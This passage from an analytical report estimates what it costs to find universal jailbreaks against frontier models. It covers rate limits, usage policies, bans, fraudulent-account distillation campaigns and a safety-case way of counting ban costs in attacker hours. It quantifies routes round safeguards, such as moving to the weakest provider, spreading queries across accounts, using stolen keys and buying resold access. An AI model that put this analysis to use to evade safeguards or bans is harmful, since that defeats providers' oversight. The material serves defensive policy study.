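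The discount for near-duplicates is one reason the two kinds of estimate differ. For cyberattacks on Grok, the average cost was $24 and the one-at-a-time estimate was $206. The higher figure also includes a longer confirmation step and an adjustment that gives less weight to candidates with success rates near the 75% threshold. Stopping at the first success doesn't explain the gap, because the expected number of candidates per success is about the same either way.

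The choice of estimate reverses the order of Grok's domains. Cyber is the cheapest by average cost but the most expensive of the four in the table. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or barely good enough to count. The real API cost for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools is probably between $24 and $206.

### The $14,200 lower bound

If no candidate works, the formula has no success rate to use, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule of thumb. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share that would work is below three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An attacker would then need to test at least 333 candidates on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost more than $14,200 per domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if a universal jailbreak exists at all.

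The $14,200 figure is difficult to reproduce. Screening 333 candidates on eight requests each takes about 2,700 attempts, so $14,200 would mean more than $5 per attempt, while the searches on Grok and Gemini cost at most 13 cents per attempt. The paper gives the same $14,200 for biology on all four models, and for attackers who skip the screen, although the formula should produce a different result in each case. The paper seems to have applied a single ceiling throughout, so the true minimum for an attacker who screens candidates could be much lower.

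FAR.AI's headline claim that prices differ more than a hundredfold depends on this bound. The difference in the number of jailbreaks found doesn't depend on it, and is strong evidence that Claude and GPT resisted these particular attacks much better. Even so, a success rate just under three in 1,000 would mean almost 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million.

### What the price leaves out

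FAR.AI fixed each candidate attack in advance and did not revise it after a refusal, so its tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful but cost more in API fees. Boundary Point Jailbreaking beat earlier Anthropic and OpenAI safeguards for a few hundred dollars in fees, so $14,200 is not a minimum for every kind of attack. Gleave said an expert needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models.

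The estimates also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect and adapt the techniques, write the software, and assemble test requests and a reliable way to judge the answers. The price per attempt appears to cover only the target model, so the automated checks would cost extra. Timm and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute prices for attackers without the tools.

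The formula also has no charge for flagged queries or lost accounts. Adding one, as Debenedetti and colleagues did for image filters, gives:

*cost ≈ candidates tried × attempts per candidate × (price per attempt + share flagged × cost per flag)*

For chemical requests on Grok, $102 pays for about 1,100 attempts at 9 cents each. If the provider flagged 10% of them and each flag cost the attacker $5, the flags would add $550, more than five times the API fees.

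Gleave thinks bans do little to deter attackers at present because new accounts are easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before an account can use the latest model, which the attacker would lose if banned before spending it. In the same example, a provider that banned each account after ten flags would close 11 accounts, and the attacker would lose nearly $5,500.

How much bans would add to these estimates depends on how often each provider flags queries. FAR.AI sent the test requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the API blocked before the model produced an answer. Claude's API blocked 100% in every domain. Grok's blocked over 80% in biology and 39% of chemical requests in both sets of test questions, but none for explosives or cyberattacks. Jailbroken requests may be blocked less often. If Grok's provider penalised only blocked requests, penalties might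 add almost nothing to the cost of a cyber jailbreak. They would add the most on Claude, where FAR.AI's search had failed.

### Moving to the weakest provider

An attacker who can't jailbreak one model can try another, so they only have to pay the lowest price among the models capable of doing what they want. Stronger safeguards on Claude don't raise that price if Grok is capable enough and cheaper to jailbreak. Similarly, a provider whose bans make losing accounts very expensive may protect its own model but send the attacker to a competitor.

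Criminals already use the weaker options. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that ThreatDown researchers found a subscription chatbot, marketed to cybercriminals, that was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. A service like this can spread the cost of one jailbreak search over all its subscribers, who don't need to run their own.

Some other models have weaker safeguards than any of the four on the leaderboard. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported bypassing the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested, including biology. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged, so an attacker who knew of it would not have to pay to find one. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a California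 startup that openly offers a version of another Chinese model with many of its safeguards removed. Gleave expects misuse to move to open-weight models if all the American companies adopt the best available safeguards.

Switching models helps an attacker only if the less protected one is good enough for the task. Several models may be good enough to help with ordinary malware, but an attacker who needs the most capable model available may have only one or two choices. FAR.AI didn't measure how much practical help the jailbroken answers would give, so its prices don't show how often a model that is cheaper to jailbreak could do the job.

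An attacker who has only a few questions and doesn't need a universal jailbreak may not have to switch. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day.

### Newer models

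FAR.AI's published prices are for models available in July 2026, and the weakest provider can change with each release. The security company F5 ranks models separately, and its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. An attacker who chose Grok because of FAR.AI's results might find the newer version much harder to jailbreak.

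Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released in November. In its chemical weapons test, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon, or roughly one success per 71 attempts and one per 18, respectively. Each successful jailbreak may work for only one request, so these rates can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak.

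## What providers' rate limits, usage policies and bans would do to these attacks

An ordinary customer running UK AISI's or FAR.AI's searches would hit rate limits and could lose accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish exact numbers for most of their rate limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many flagged queries it takes to lose an account.

### Rate limits by tier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sort API customers into tiers and give higher limits to those who have spent more or have a longer history. The figures below come from each company's *Rate limits* page, as of late November 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic and September for Google. The OpenAI figures are for its Astra, Sol and Terra models, and the Anthropic figures are for Claude Fable 5.x.

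| Tier | To qualify | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 a month |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic Start | history and standing | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 a month |
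| Anthropic Build | history and standing | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic Scale | history and standing | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 a month |
| Google Tier 1 | linked billing account | shown in account | shown in account | $250 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days | shown in account | shown in account | $2,000 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days | shown in account | shown in account | $20,000 or more |

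Google also limits how much some customers can spend in any ten minutes, from $10 in Tier 1 to $200 in Tier 3.

These limits let an attacker send many queries quickly. An attacker with $5 of credit can send 5,000 requests a minute, so 100,000 queries could take 20 minutes, compared with three and a half days at 20 requests a minute.

Because providers also limit tokens per minute, long prompts and answers reduce the number of requests an attacker can send. An attacker sending 5,000 requests a minute on OpenAI's Build tier can use an average of only 200 tokens per request, including the answer. On Claude Fable 5.x, the Start tier's output limit would hold an attacker to 1,000 requests a minute if answers averaged 100 tokens.

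The spending caps wouldn't stop most of these searches either. UK AISI's search cost $330, less than the $500 cap on the lowest standard tier at both OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's average of $278 for a universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly above Google's Tier 1 cap, but an account can reach the next tier with $100 in payments and a three-day wait.

Anthropic starts some organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it doesn't publish, and raises those limits as the organisation builds up a history. It describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

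### From a warning to a ban

All three companies forbid jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking as an example. It also prohibits coordinating malicious activity across accounts, automating account creation and using another account to get round a ban. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among its reasons for warning a customer. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits attempts to circumvent safety protections.

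The penalties generally escalate, although none of the companies promises a warning first. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that Anthropic warns API customers according to "ongoing thresholds" of violations across their whole account. OpenAI may warn a customer or suspend or permanently close their account, and continued violations after a warning can lead to closure. Google sends notices, and after repeated violations it may restrict access to the AI product or to the person's Google account, which for many people includes their email.

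According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan Gemini API traffic, and staff also manually review projects whose activity remains suspicious. For Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, the company's 2025 *Abuse monitoring* documentation says employees may ask customers to explain flagged prompts. Google may suspend or terminate a customer's access if they don't fix the problem or if the abuse is severe.

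Customers of all three can appeal. OpenAI warns that a review may not restore the account.

Identity checks are less common than these penalties. Anthropic is introducing them for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. OpenAI requires identity or age verification for some accounts and may disable an account until the customer completes the check.

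Vetted access is the permitted way to get weaker safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let eligible customers apply for adjusted safeguards in those fields. OpenAI's programme for verified researchers, described in its GPT-5.6 system card, serves a similar purpose.

### Anthropic's October 2026 change

Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. One gathers scattered rules about fake accounts and disguised propaganda into a single section. A new rule prohibits "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty toward the company's models.

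Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule on cruelty to Claude doesn't target legitimate testing, and that the main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation. Most automated attacks start a new conversation for each prompt, so the rule probably adds almost nothing to the cost of a search.

### What the companies keep secret

Anthropic gives no values for its warning thresholds. The three companies' public rules also leave out how long they take to act on a flag, how much weight they give each flag, and how they determine that two accounts belong to the same person. An outsider would need this information to calculate the cost of an attack.

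Providers have a good reason to keep the ban threshold secret, because an attacker who knew it could stop just short of it. But the secrecy means honest customers can't tell how close they are to a ban.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Honest users need that information to know why an answer is missing or worse than usual, but it is also the signal that Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses.

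### Days and accounts for three attacks

Since the ban thresholds are secret, any estimate of lost accounts has to assume them. The table uses three query counts from earlier attacks: 20 is roughly what PAIR needed for one request, 10,000 was Best-of-N's limit for one request, and 660,000 is the search against Anthropic's classifiers. The calculation is simple:

*time = queries ÷ requests per minute*

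*accounts = queries × share flagged ÷ flags per account*

| | 20 queries | 10,000 queries | 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | | | |
| 50 requests a minute (illustrative) | 24 seconds | 3.3 hours | 9.2 days |
| 4,000 a minute (Anthropic Start) | under 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 5,000 a minute (OpenAI Build) | under 1 second | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 million tokens a minute (OpenAI Build), 1,000 per query | about 1 second | 10 minutes | 11 hours |
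| **Accounts used** | | | |
| Half flagged, ban after 10 flags | 1 | 500 | 33,000 |
| Half flagged, ban after 100 flags | 1 | 50 | 3,300 |
| 10% flagged, ban after 10 flags | 1 | 100 | 6,600 |
| 1% flagged, ban after 10 flags | 1 | 10 | 660 |

The flag shares and ban thresholds are all invented, although a flag share of one half is roughly the lowest in the older attacks on image filters. The account rows are calculated as if the provider bans an account as soon as it reaches the threshold and the attacker always has another account ready.

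The times assume that the attacker can send queries in parallel. If the attacker had to send them one at a time and each answer took three seconds, 660,000 queries would take 23 days.

Even with these uncertainties, bans matter much more for long attacks than for short ones. The 20-query attack and a good template that works within five tries each need only one account under every assumption in the table, so rate limits and bans do little to stop someone with one question and an efficient method.

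A threshold of ten flags is also too strict for business customers. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, an honest company would collect ten flags in about 20,000 queries, so a provider that banned accounts at a lifetime total of ten would eventually ban most of its large customers. It could instead base bans on the share of queries flagged, count only serious flags, or have someone review the account first. A less strict rule would ban fewer accounts, so 33,000 is probably near the upper end of what the longest search would use.

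### Why bans cost more than waiting

Waiting nine days at 50 requests a minute is inconvenient, but it takes the attacker almost no work, and they still have their account at the end.

A ban makes the attacker pay for a replacement account. At $1 each, 33,000 accounts would cost $33,000, which is 100 times the $330 in API fees. If the attacker used OpenAI's Build tier and forfeited $5 of credit with each ban, the total would be $165,000. Identity verification could raise the price a great deal if it applied to every new account, but it currently applies to only some.

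A ban can also slow the attacker down. A replacement account has no history, so it may start in Anthropic's Evaluation tier or Google's lowest tier, and reaching Google's top tier takes at least 30 days.

But bans have this effect only if they come quickly. Suppose the provider takes some time to act after the tenth flag, and the attacker keeps sending queries until it does. Each account then lasts for about this many queries:

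*queries per account ≈ flags allowed ÷ share flagged + requests per minute × minutes until the ban*

With half the queries flagged, the 660,000-query search would use:

| Delay between tenth flag and ban | Accounts at 50 requests a minute | Accounts at 5,000 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 minute | 9,429 | 132 |
| 1 hour | 219 | 3 |
| 1 day | 10 | 1 |

At 5,000 requests a minute, the attacker finishes on the first account before a daily review happens. A low rate limit therefore delays the attacker and also limits how much they can do before the provider reacts. This seems the best argument for Anthropic's Evaluation tier. Honest new users rarely need thousands of requests a minute on their first day, so a low limit for new accounts should do little harm.

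### Failed attempts draw the flags

Bans mostly penalise the search for a jailbreak, because safeguards often catch the prompts that fail and usually miss the ones that work. Under the table's first assumption, the 660,000-query search produces 330,000 flags. Using the finished jailbreak for 100 questions would add one more flag if the classifier still caught 1% of them.

Someone who copies or buys a working jailbreak skips the many queries needed to find one, and may never be flagged often enough to approach a ban. Bans are therefore much better at stopping people from discovering universal jailbreaks than from using them. To catch users, a provider needs either monitoring that can recognise harmful conversations after the classifiers have let them through, or a patch that makes the jailbreak fail, so that anyone who keeps trying the old prompt starts being flagged.

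The same asymmetry affects security researchers, who spend most of their time on attempts that fail and report the ones that work. If each blocked query in He and colleagues' 1,580-query test on Claude had counted as a flag, and each account had been banned after ten flags, the test would have used 64 accounts. Under Anthropic's policy, a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. This gives some protection to a user who triggers a block by accident, but less to a researcher who is deliberately trying to get past the filter.

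### Mistaken bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. The figures include bans for things like opening an account from an unsupported country.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
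| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Appeals rose about as fast as bans, but the share that succeeded more than tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it became more willing to correct them. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

They also show only roughly how many bans were mistaken. The 42,000 reversals are probably a minimum, because some innocent people don't appeal. If the bans that weren't appealed had been mistaken as often as appeals succeeded, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That is surely too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many of the other accounts may have been fake or automated.

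A mistaken ban can do more damage to a business than a correct one does to an attacker who expects to lose accounts. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, is one company's unverified account of losing access across the whole organisation. The company said its administrators couldn't see usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. They didn't know the reason for the ban, and wondered whether it was conversations about fertiliser. Anthropic offers a review to members of an organisation it has put on hold, but warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than usual.

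Faster bans would make this problem worse. In the delay table, providers that act within a minute do best, but that leaves no time for a person to check whether a burst of flags came from an attacker or an agricultural company. A provider could avoid some of the harm by slowing the account while someone reviews it, which would stop most of a long search without cutting off the customer.

### Security researchers and a safe harbour

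A researcher who tests a model's safeguards without permission breaks the same rules as an attacker. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited both "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. Anthropic's policy exempts security research from its hacking rules if the system's owner has authorised it, and testing Claude's guardrails also requires Anthropic's permission. One way to get that permission is through the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program listed on Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages.

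Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these rules discourage useful research because people fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They thought company-run access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part. They proposed two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.
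- **A technical safe harbour.** The company protects those researchers from account suspensions. It could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for them, or give them a fair appeals process.

The legal promise seems easy to justify. Criminals don't rely on the company's goodwill, and the promise wouldn't cover them anyway. Researchers and companies could disagree about what good faith means, especially if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, but disclosure rules can resolve most of these disputes.

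Providers have better reasons to hesitate over the technical one. A researcher's queries look just like an attacker's, so attackers have an incentive to pose as researchers. An exemption from bans would also save a lot of money for anyone running a long search. UK AISI's accounts were exempt, which is why its search cost $330 rather than $330 plus the cost of thousands of accounts. If a university approved applicants carelessly, or someone stole a researcher's login, an attacker could get the same exemption.

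Those risks justify limiting the exemption rather than refusing it. The provider could verify the researcher's identity, agree on the models and subjects in advance, and set a query budget large enough for the study but not far larger, so that a researcher who needed 10,000 queries would not get 660,000. It could also keep monitoring the account and contact the researcher before suspending it, as Google's cloud documentation already allows for business customers.

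A vetting process would still leave out people who find a problem by accident or can't show a university affiliation. A quick appeal may matter more to them than an exemption. Longpre and colleagues' proposal would be easier to judge if providers published how many researchers they ban and how long appeals take, but Anthropic's totals don't separate researchers from other users.

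## The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in 2026

The estimate of 33,000 lost accounts assumes that the attacker always has another one ready. Some of the best evidence on whether anyone could get that many comes from a different kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and its answer, or roughly one query.

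The companies behind the accounts wanted to distil Claude, which means training a less capable model on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because these companies were copying Claude without permission, from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access.

### Exchanges per account

The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each on average, but use per account varied widely. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

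Later disclosures vary just as much. In a June letter, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives figures for several more campaigns.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
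| Moonshot's part of that total | "hundreds" | over 3.4 million | roughly 3,400 to 17,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |

None of these figures shows how many exchanges an account can make before Anthropic bans it, because an operator may spread traffic over many accounts or stop using one before anyone notices it.

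According to Anthropic, the accused companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The companies therefore may not have opened the accounts themselves, and the 24,000 accounts are better evidence of how many resellers can supply than of how many one rich company can buy for its own use.

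### Why a jailbreak search would use up accounts faster

Most of the distillation prompts probably looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request many honest customers also make. A classifier for biological or cyber misuse would be unlikely to flag it.

A jailbreak search gets flagged much more often. The estimate of 33,000 accounts is based on each lasting only 20 queries. If each lasted 670, the same search would need about 985 accounts.

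Distillers can also use nearly every answer as training data. If an account costs $10 and yields 670 answers, it adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each answer. If a jailbreaker's account costs the same but lasts only 20 queries, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each query, and most of those queries fail.

Anthropic reported that an unnamed lab ran something close to a jailbreak search. The lab wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, much of which Anthropic hides, partly because it makes valuable training data. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. In a campaign of a million exchanges, 12,000 test requests would add only 1.2% to the total. A universal jailbreak offers the same saving, since one search serves many later requests.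 Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the lab lost during the test, which would be a much better guide to the cost of jailbreaking than the 24,000 figure.

### Responses to the accusations

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that outside researchers also saw a lack of evidence.

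The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September and extended it to six companies. They also judged, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the Chinese government probably knew. The ministry called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

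Anthropic has a policy interest in this dispute as well as a commercial one, because it supports US restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in February that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, with help from industry partners who had seen the same activity.

Who was behind the accounts matters less for judging how many accounts an attacker can obtain. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts in its own records much more easily than it can prove who was using them, so its totals seem more reliable than its attributions.

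### Detecting the campaigns

The campaigns are an example of why a provider needs batch-level monitoring. Anthropic detected them from huge volumes of repetitive requests rather than from any single prompt. The requests were spread over many accounts and aimed at the few abilities most useful for training a model. Anthropic then linked the accounts through signs such as coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

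Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Despite the detection, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges in total, about 20 times as many as UK AISI's longest search against Anthropic's classifiers. A monitor that detects a campaign only after several million exchanges would be far too slow to stop a jailbreak search. But a jailbreak search would produce many more flags, which should make it easier to detect early.

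In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts, and was sharing its findings with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, because fraudsters had exploited those most often. This supports the concern that attackers would pose as researchers to get a safe harbour.

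By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it could act against all of them together. It could also demand identity verification from accounts that showed signs of resale. It had also made Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes copied answers less useful for training.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could also hinder jailbreakers, who often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. But honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. That seems a serious drawback in a system with many false alarms, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June promise to tell users about some downgraded requests.

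### Why ban totals don't show deterrence

Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. The almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter would be about 0.2% of that total.

A large number of bans does not show that bans deter attackers, since perfect deterrence would leave hardly any attackers to ban. The total rises when detection improves, but also when more people attack, when the provider bans more innocent customers, or when the same attacker keeps coming back. An attacker who replaces 5,000 banned accounts adds another 5,000 to the total if those are banned too.

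According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. A count of banned accounts would make this enforcement look successful even though the campaign continued.

Traffic figures don't show much deterrence either, since distillation continued after the February crackdown. The June letter's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average about 640,000 a day. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. The two periods overlap, and Alibaba may have increased its traffic or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

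In the clearest case of an attacker giving up on a model, safeguards mattered more than bans. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards in that field than other Claude models. Anthropic says the safeguards made the attempt less productive, and that Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the protections there were weaker. The safeguards helped protect Fable 5, but Zhipu continued its work with the other two models.

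### The price of accounts

The price of resold access is easier to find than the price of an account. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that customers in China may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price to use Claude. At that discount, the $330 in API fees for UK AISI's search would fall to between $33 and $99. This is a price for usage and can't be converted into a price per account.

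The table uses an illustrative price of $10 per account, along with $1 and $100 for comparison. The numbers of accounts are the earlier estimates for 20, 10,000 and 660,000 queries, assuming that half the queries are flagged and an account is banned after ten flags.

| Accounts used | At $1 each | At $10 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| 500 | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
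| 33,000 | $33,000 | $330,000 | $3.3 million |

At $10 each, replacing accounts in the longest search would cost 1,000 times as much as the API fees.

A reseller's customer might not pay for each lost account, because the reseller bears the loss and spreads it across all its customers. But if a customer paid $99 and got 33,000 accounts banned, a sensible reseller would presumably raise that customer's price or cut them off.

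Buying from a reseller has other risks for a jailbreaker. Uren reports that some resellers charge for a leading model but send the requests to a cheaper one, so an attacker could run the whole search against the wrong model. Some also sell records of their customers' prompts and answers, which would include any jailbreak the attacker wanted to keep secret.

### What different attackers could afford

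Lone attackers could easily pay for one account. Some could pay $5,000 for 500 accounts, but few would spend that on a single question, and managing that many is a lot of work for one person. Hardly any could afford $330,000.

An attacker with stolen access is the exception, because the victim pays for the queries. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen API key, the credential that lets software use an account, for roughly three weeks. At 50 requests a minute, that would be long enough to send 660,000 queries. A search that drew hundreds of thousands of flags would probably get the key banned much sooner, but the ban would fall on the company it was stolen from.

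A criminal group could treat $5,000 as a business expense. It might even justify $330,000 if it could sell access to the jailbroken model, as the sellers of the subscription chatbot built on jailbroken Grok did. With 1,000 subscribers, the accounts would cost $330 per subscriber. The investment would be risky because the developer could patch the jailbreak before the group earned the money back. Most groups would do better with a cheaper attack or a less protected model.

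A state or a large company could afford any amount in the table. The 2026 campaigns suggest that enough accounts are available too, since two of the account totals are close to 25,000. But a jailbreak search would use up accounts much faster than those campaigns did. At 50 requests a minute, it would need about 3,600 new accounts a day for nine days, and the published figures don't show whether resellers could supply them at that rate.

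These attackers may also differ more in money than in skill. In its September report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist, several individual criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to help run campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If AI reduces the labour of a jailbreak search in the same way, the cost of accounts will become a larger part of the obstacle to a lone attacker.

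For states and large companies, getting caught may have worse consequences than losing accounts. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and a company that does business in the United States could face sanctions. The threat of sanctions looks weak so far. According to Uren, the US government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

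## Measuring the cost of a ban in hours of attacker effort

Price per account is a suitable measure of a ban's cost for an attacker who can buy accounts in bulk, but a lone beginner who gets banned mostly loses time, because they have to get back onto the service before trying anything else. Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to count that time in their May 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In their example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm low enough.

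The argument covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer needs to estimate how many hours the safeguards add to such an attempt and how many novices would give up as a result.

### Separate tests for jailbreaks and bans

In the main test, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of the project. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

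During this test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds hours to their score instead of banning them. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic. Testers still have a reason to avoid bans because their pay depends on how well they do.

A separate red team works out how many hours to add for a ban. Its members try to regain access under the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the testers can't use. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks.

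Suppose a tester searches for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts along the way, and the second team finds that regaining access takes five hours. The tester's total is then:

*effort = 40 + 6 × 5 = 70 hours*

The paper doesn't give a figure for the hours each ban adds, so the five hours here are invented. Using the same figure for every ban may also be too simple. Someone with one passport might find it much harder to return after a second or third ban than after the first, and a test that measured only first returns would miss this.

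Most of the other choices in the main test make the safeguards look weaker than they are, so that the developer doesn't underestimate the risk. The testers are more skilled than novices, know at least as much about the safeguards, and can start with whichever requests seem easiest. They can also submit an answer every five minutes without a penalty for mistakes, while a novice who acted on a wrong answer could lose days.

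### From hours to risk

The developer puts the combined curve into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what people could do without it. The model calculates risk as:

*risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success*

The average chance of success depends on how long novices are willing to keep going and how likely they are to have succeeded by then. Safeguards lower it by delaying each stage of the project:

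*P*(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *P*(*r* ÷ *Q*) without them

Here *P* is the chance of success after a given time, *r* is the number of answers the novice has obtained, *Q* is the number of requests they would make per hour without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. A novice with 50 answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but the safeguards add *E*(50) hours to the time needed to get those answers.

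Suppose, for example, that the project takes 600 hours without an assistant and 200 with an unprotected one, and that anyone who finishes it succeeds. Suppose also that half the people still working give up during each additional 200 hours.

| Scenario | Hours needed | Successes per 1,000 who start | Extra successes due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 600 | 125 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 200 | 500 | 375 |
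| Safeguards, 40 hours of search | 240 | 435 | 310 |
| Safeguards, search and six bans | 270 | 392 | 267 |

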